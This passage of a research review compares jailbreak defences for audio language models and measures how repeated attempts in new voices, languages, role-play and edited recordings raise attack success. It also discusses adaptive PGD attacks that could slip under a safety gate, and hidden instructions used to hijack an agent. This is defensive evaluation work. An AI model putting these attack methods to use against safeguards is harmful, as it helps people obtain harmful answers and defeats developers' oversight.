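| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% / 2.2% / 2.1% | 1.7% / 6.2% / 2.2% |

RRS increased over-refusal by only 0.88 points on average. The choice of harmless questions probably helped. Training the first word with random harmless questions instead of the matched ones made over-refusal 6.2 points higher on average. This agrees with the finding from text models that harmless training questions work best when they share phrases with the harmful ones.

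The harmless test questions may have been too easy, however, since the original models hardly ever refused them. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which the words sound dangerous but background sounds show that the situation is innocent. Qwen2-Audio refused 17.8% of these requests, the lowest rate among 12 models, and the highest was 66.2%. According to the paper, earlier work on balancing safety and over-refusal in audio models had used only text questions converted to speech.

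Yang and colleagues designed RRS for plain harmful questions and say that jailbreaks and adversarial audio may still pose a risk, so testing it on jailbreaks goes beyond what they claimed it could do.

### The same test for several defences

Liao and colleagues, the developers of AEGIS, ran that test on Qwen2-Audio in September 2026, alongside their own defence and several others. They used three collections of harmful audio:

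- AJailBench contributed 1,490 recordings of jailbreak prompts.
- JALMBench contributed 946, some with plain harmful questions in different voices and languages and some with requests split between text and speech.
- SACRED-Bench contributed 1,364 conversations in which two speakers discuss something harmful, each with an innocent-looking written question that refers to it.

They measured over-refusal with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions for finding over-cautious models.

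| Defence | AJailBench, unsafe | JALMBench, unsafe | SACRED-Bench, unsafe | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| *SARSteer* | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| Transcribing the audio first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| AEGIS, trained without the collection being tested | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

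RRS made the model less safe on JALMBench and made little difference on the other two collections. The number of recordings that drew unsafe answers rose from 158 to 249 on JALMBench, and fell from 187 to 173 on AJailBench and from 579 to 528 on SACRED-Bench. The change on AJailBench is small enough to be chance, but the increase on JALMBench is not. The model refused 36.8% of the XSTest questions before RRS and nearly half after it, an increase of 11.3 points.

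Other defences also gave uneven results. Transcribing the audio with Whisper stopped nearly all the SACRED-Bench jailbreaks but almost doubled the unsafe answers on JALMBench. *SARSteer*, which shifts the model's internal signals in a direction computed from a written refusal, reduced unsafe answers on all three collections but made the model refuse more than three quarters of the harmless questions. Results from any one collection could therefore have been very misleading.

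Liao and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, which weakens the comparison, especially for RRS, because they retrained it on the data they used for AEGIS. Their harmless examples were general instructions and the benign questions from an existing benchmark, so RRS was apparently trained without the closely matched pairs that its developers had built for it. This could explain some of the extra over-refusal. It might also have made s less accurate, because the harmful and harmless examples would then differ more in subject and style.

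*SARSteer* also retrained RRS on Qwen2-Audio, using only 100 samples. The attack success rate rose from 48.8% to 54.0% on AJailBench and from 51.6% to 52.4% on plain spoken questions. RRS had worked well on very similar spoken questions in its developers' own tests, so the retraining evidently didn't reproduce the original method. *SARSteer* attributes this to the small training set. The result is therefore weak evidence about how RRS handles unfamiliar jailbreaks.

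Neither comparison tested a model trained by Yang and colleagues. They planned to release their weights, and running those on the three collections would be a fairer test. For now, there is no good evidence that RRS protects against jailbreaks, and the evidence that it makes some jailbreaks more successful comes from a competitor's version of it.

### Detecting harmful intent inside the model

AEGIS is based on a different account of why jailbreaks work, in which the model still represents the risk but fails to turn it into a refusal. Liao and colleagues concluded this after training a simple classifier on each layer's output to tell recordings that had jailbroken a model from harmless ones. The classifiers did well in the middle and later layers, even though the model gave almost no probability to words that begin a refusal.

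Roh and colleagues described a similar split in models they had fine-tuned on harmless speech. The models could still detect harmful content but no longer refused it.

But a classifier may be able to read information that the model doesn't use. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this by removing the signal that separates harmful from harmless questions, one layer at a time, and measuring how far the model's first word shifted from refusing towards complying. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the signal was almost perfectly readable at layer 8, yet removing it there shifted the measure by only 0.1, compared with 7.1 at layer 16. Their harmless questions came from templates, and when they recalculated the signal using naturally worded ones, the effect at layer 16 fell to 1.8. A classifier can therefore pick up differences in wording as well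 as in harmfulness.

AEGIS doesn't need the model to use the signal, only for the signal to be there. Its middle-layer classifier, called the gate, gives each request a risk score g between 0 and 1. The extra weights in the later layers, called adapters, use that score when they change the model's internal signal h:

h ← h + α × g × B(A(h))

A and B are small trained matrices, as in LoRA, and α sets the strength of the change. Once the risk score passes a threshold, the system raises α step by step until the model meets a set criterion for refusing.

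The gate mainly prevents the model from refusing harmless requests. When Liao and colleagues removed it from Qwen2-Audio and left the adapters on for every input, unsafe answers stayed at or below 2.2%, but over-refusal rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points with the gate.

### How well AEGIS worked on held-out collections

Averaged over six models, AEGIS cut unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% on familiar collections, but over-refusal rose by 6.3 percentage points. On held-out collections, it cut unsafe answers to an average of 2.6%, the strongest published result on unfamiliar collections among the defences compared here. This shows that training on a fixed set of attacks can also protect against attacks outside that set.

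Some results were much weaker than the average. For Voxtral Small, the largest of the six models at 24 billion parameters, unsafe answers on AJailBench fell from 18.9% to 0.6% when that collection was included in training, but only to 10.3% when it was held out. On JALMBench they fell from 22.8% to 0.6% when it was included and to 13.2% when it was held out, so more than half of the unsafe answers remained on each held-out collection. With Gemma 4 E4B, 7.5% of answers on JALMBench were unsafe when it was held out, and 0.2% when it was included.

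SACRED-Bench showed the opposite pattern. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time when AEGIS had been trained on these conversations, and never when it hadn't. Phi-4's rate was also lower without that training, at zero compared with 1.3%. It would be odd for a gate to recognise harmful conversations better without having been trained on any.

One possible explanation is that the gate learned to treat unusual audio as dangerous. Its harmless training examples were ordinary instructions in synthetic speech, and so were the questions used to measure over-refusal. A gate that flagged every conversation between two people would score perfectly on SACRED-Bench, and the over-refusal test would not reveal the mistake. Testing the gate on harmless conversations, and on harmless questions in the languages and voices of the JALMBench recordings, would show whether it responds to intent or format.

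The same doubt applies to SALMONN-Guard, a separate safety model that checks the audio before the main model answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of overlapping speech, speech over other sounds, and conversations, then tested it on two kinds of attack that were not in its training data (*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, 2025).

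| Attack | Success against undefended Qwen2.5-Omni | Success against SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds (SACRED-Bench) | 92.8% | 11.3% |
| Requests split between text and speech | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Edited recordings | 33.0% | 3.0% |

The researchers take this as a sign that the guard learned the general principles of audio manipulation. But the unfamiliar attacks were much less effective against the undefended model, so they may have been easier to recognise. The guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips used as a control for the familiar overlapping sounds, but the two new kinds of attack had no such control. More than 80% of the training examples were harmful, so the guard may tend to flag anything unfamiliar.

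### The judge and the missing attacker

The very low unsafe rates for AEGIS also depend on the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, the same model Peng and colleagues used as a filter. On ready-made templates, the filter reduced attack success only from 42.3% to 24.4%, so it passed more than half of the answers that their own judge, GPT-4o, labelled harmful. On the SACRED-Bench conversations, Llama Guard rated 42.5% of undefended Qwen2-Audio's answers unsafe, whereas the benchmark's developers reported 96.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

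A more sensitive judge would probably find more unsafe answers both with and without AEGIS, so 0.4% may understate the share of jailbreaks that get through. The improvement would probably remain, because an outright refusal contains little unsafe content for a judge to miss.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AEGIS against adaptive attacks. This matters because the adapters do nothing when the gate's score is below its threshold. A perturbation that pushes the score below the threshold would leave the original model's refusals as the only protection. The developers could respond by running PGD against the gate during training, which would turn AEGIS into a form of adversarial training.

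## Repeated attempts against ten open audio models

Most tests of AEGIS and its rivals counted one answer per recording. But an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again in another voice or language, without any access to the model's weights. In an experiment in their May 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues measured how much retrying helps the attacker. The two defences they tested, an input filter and a safety instruction, don't involve adversarial training. The experiment is still useful for judging adversarial training because it shows how much a safety rate depends on the number of attempts.

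### Twenty versions of each request

The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of written requests, and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser.

The main attack used 20 spoken versions of each harmful request. The first was the plain version, in which a middle-aged man speaks neutral English at normal speed. The other 19 used random combinations of language, accent, mood, age, gender and speaking rate. The attack succeeded if any of the 20 versions drew a harmful answer. The method comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024).

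Of the 2,000 recordings, 1,717 were translations into one of nine languages other than English. A second attack kept the English words and the original voice but edited the recording in 20 ways, for example by changing its tempo or adding an echo. Two models, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. The edited versions raised their rates to only 3% and 1%, while the new voices and languages raised them to 44% and 24%. Translation may account for much of that difference, but Feng and colleagues didn't test voices and languages separately.

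False alarms from the judge, a language model, add up over 20 attempts, as they do over many PGD iterations. But the low rates for edited recordings suggest that false alarms were rare here, at least for answers to English requests. The judge also agreed well with human annotators on a sample of answers.

### What the filter and the instruction prevented

The filter, VoiceShield, is a small classifier that checks the audio of each request and replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal if it classifies the request as malicious. The other defence, a "defensive prompt", is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally, even on sensitive subjects. The table gives averages over the ten models.

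| Defence | Plain request | Role-play rewording, one attempt | 20 edited recordings | 20 voices and languages | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| Input filter | 4.4% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 9.7% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The filter did almost nothing against the main attack. Each average covers 1,000 combinations of a request and a model, so the filter prevented 17 jailbreaks and caused 136 extra refusals of benign requests. Even the 17 are uncertain, because results vary slightly between runs. On MOSS-Audio-8B, the attack success rate rose from 59% to 61% with the filter on, and the filter can't have caused that increase because it can only replace answers with refusals.

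Feng and colleagues describe the filter as relatively precise, and this was true for recordings that contained an explicit jailbreak prompt, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The filter cut the success rate of those attacks from 17.6% to 0.4%. It seems to recognise the typical wording of jailbreaks much better than a harmful request in ordinary words. It also did little against the edited English recordings, so translation isn't the only reason it failed.

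The defensive prompt prevented 360 jailbreaks and caused 290 extra refusals. This is a far better trade-off, but the models then refused nearly half of the benign requests, which would be too many for most developers. Ordinary users might see fewer refusals, because the benign test requests can touch on subjects such as drugs and fraud. Users can also rephrase a refused question, whereas in the experiment each benign request was tried only once.

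The prompt also worked unevenly. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 55% of the harmful requests without it and 1% with it, but its refusals of benign requests rose from 6% to 53%. On MOSS-Audio-4B, attack success rose from 12% to 22% with the prompt.

Developers of commercial models face the same trade-off. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes repeated safety tests during the training of Amazon's Nova 2 models, which include a voice model. Adding more safety data did not steadily improve the defence, partly because the developers also added borderline examples to prevent over-refusal.

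The 20-version attack took about 75 seconds per request, compared with about 3 for a plain request. Speech synthesis took 43 of the 75 seconds, and the attacker can reuse the recordings against other models. Role-play took 12 seconds and succeeded almost as often against undefended models, so an attacker who doesn't care which request gets answered would need about 32 seconds per success with role-play and 163 with the 20 versions. But 75 seconds would hardly deter someone who wants one particular answer.

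### The arithmetic of repetition

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For undefended models, the single-attempt success rate p was 7.1% on the plain requests. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would produce at least one success 77% of the time, but the measured figure was 45.8%.

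The calculation assumes that each new version is as likely to work as the plain one, that all requests and models are equally vulnerable, and that attempts succeed or fail independently of one another. It doesn't apply to replays of the same recording. The models always chose their most probable next token, so a replay should produce nearly the same answer, and 20 replays would leave the success rate close to 7.1%.

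The models clearly weren't equally vulnerable. The next table applies the formula to each one separately, using its own success rate on plain requests.

| Undefended model | Plain request | 20 attempts, predicted | 20 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 99% | 55% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 99% | 66% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 94% | 60% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 77% | 59% |
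| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 71% | 53% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 33% | 53% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 18% | 32% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 18% | 12% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The predictions average 51%, close to the measured 45.8%, so differences between models explain much of the gap. But the errors for individual models are large and partly cancel in the average. The five models that were weakest on plain requests were jailbroken less often than predicted, probably because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Four of the other five were jailbroken more often than predicted, which suggests that the new voices and languages worked better on them than the plain version did.

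For the same average chance of success, repeated attempts always succeed less often when difficulty varies. Suppose that 48% of the combinations of request and model have a 15% chance of success at each attempt and the rest have none. The average chance is still about 7%, but 20 attempts produce a success only 46% of the time, because repetition cannot help where there is no chance of success.

That example fits the measured figures, but so do others. In the example, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 48% of the time. If the chances vary smoothly, following a Beta distribution with the same average and the same result after 20 attempts, the figure would be about 68%. According to *Escaping Alignment*, earlier research on text models assumed a Beta distribution to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to a thousand. The data from 20 attempts can't show which distribution is right,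 so a developer who expects attackers to try 100 times has to test 100 attempts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar effect of unequal difficulty in a text-based AI agent (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The team hid malicious instructions in data that the agent read, and tried each of five attacks 25 times. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 attempts would have been practically certain.

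With the defensive prompt, the measured success rate was instead higher than predicted. Plain requests succeeded 0.3% of the time, which predicts 5.8% for 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 9.8%. Unequal difficulty can't explain a result above the prediction, so the new versions probably worked better than the plain one.

However, the 0.3% comes from only three harmful answers in 1,000, and its 95% interval gives predictions from 2% to 16%. The results for individual models are better evidence. Eight models gave no harmful answers to plain requests under the defensive prompt, yet they account for 66 of the 98 successes after 20 versions. Replaying the plain recording would have produced almost no successes on these models, so the changes of voice and language must have caused nearly all 66.

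### Testing an adversarially trained model the same way

A safety rate from one attempt per request can miss most of this risk. Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat had perfect safety scores on 100 plain requests, but repeated attempts still succeeded on 24 and 44 of them, respectively. The 3-billion-parameter model that Alexos and colleagues adversarially trained also answered all 66 unaltered test questions safely. With so few questions, a perfect score can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 4.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. This is an upper bound, not an estimate of how the model would do.

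The same problem affects the result under attack. PGD broke that model on 28.8% of clips, but each search of 50 gradient iterations started from a single recording. An attacker could have the question read in five voices and run PGD on each. The success rate would stay at 28.8% if success depends only on the question, but rise to 82% if the five searches are independent. The actual rate is probably between these, and testing several recordings of each question would measure it.

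A fair test would run the same spoken variants on the base model, the safety-tuned copy and the adversarially trained version, and record which attempts succeed for each request. It should report results for English variants and translations separately, because a model could learn to withstand a new speaker and still fail in another language. Starting PGD from each variant would show whether the two methods work better together. The test should also include benign requests in the same voices and languages to measure over-refusal.

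The attempts have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts, N. A value near 1 means nearly every attempt drew a new response. A value near 1/N means the attacker has mostly repeated the same attempt, so a low success rate is weak evidence that persistence fails.

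It also gives a simple measure of effort. If k of M recorded attempts succeed, and an attacker makes them in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

With three successes in 20 attempts, the average is 5.25. The paper reports the median of these averages across requests that broke at least once. Like the Amazon study's average iteration counts, this median leaves out requests that never broke, so their share has to be reported beside it.

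### Deployed voice models

Feng and colleagues did not test commercial voice assistants, which can have extra safeguards around the model. Developers have published some safety results for these products, but apparently not how many attempts or hours an attacker needs.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). On difficult spoken requests involving illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety on both real users' recordings and synthetic ones, compared with 0.74 and 0.63 respectively for the model it replaced. Human testers also tried audio perturbations on the model without its external safeguards, and OpenAI reports that follow-up rounds confirmed its fixes were robust. OpenAI doesn't report how long the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

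Other developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) mentions adversarial testing of a live voice model but gives no attack results. Amazon adapted its automated attacks to the Nova 2 Sonic voice model but published no figures on effort.

Government testers measure how much effort jailbreaks take, but their published figures don't report voice attacks separately. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that its experts found jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, gives the times for such a pair as about ten minutes and more than seven hours. Davies credits targeted work by the developers, such as separate classifiers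 and extra training, more than the models' greater general ability. The protection can also be narrow, as one model withstood biological requests for about five hours but other harmful requests for about ten minutes.

A deployed service can also respond to repeated attempts. GPT-Live's monitors can end a voice conversation when they detect high-risk content, and OpenAI can act against accounts that repeatedly misuse it. If a service blocked an account after five refused requests, most attackers would not reach a twentieth attempt without opening new accounts. Someone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as those in the experiment, faces no such limit.
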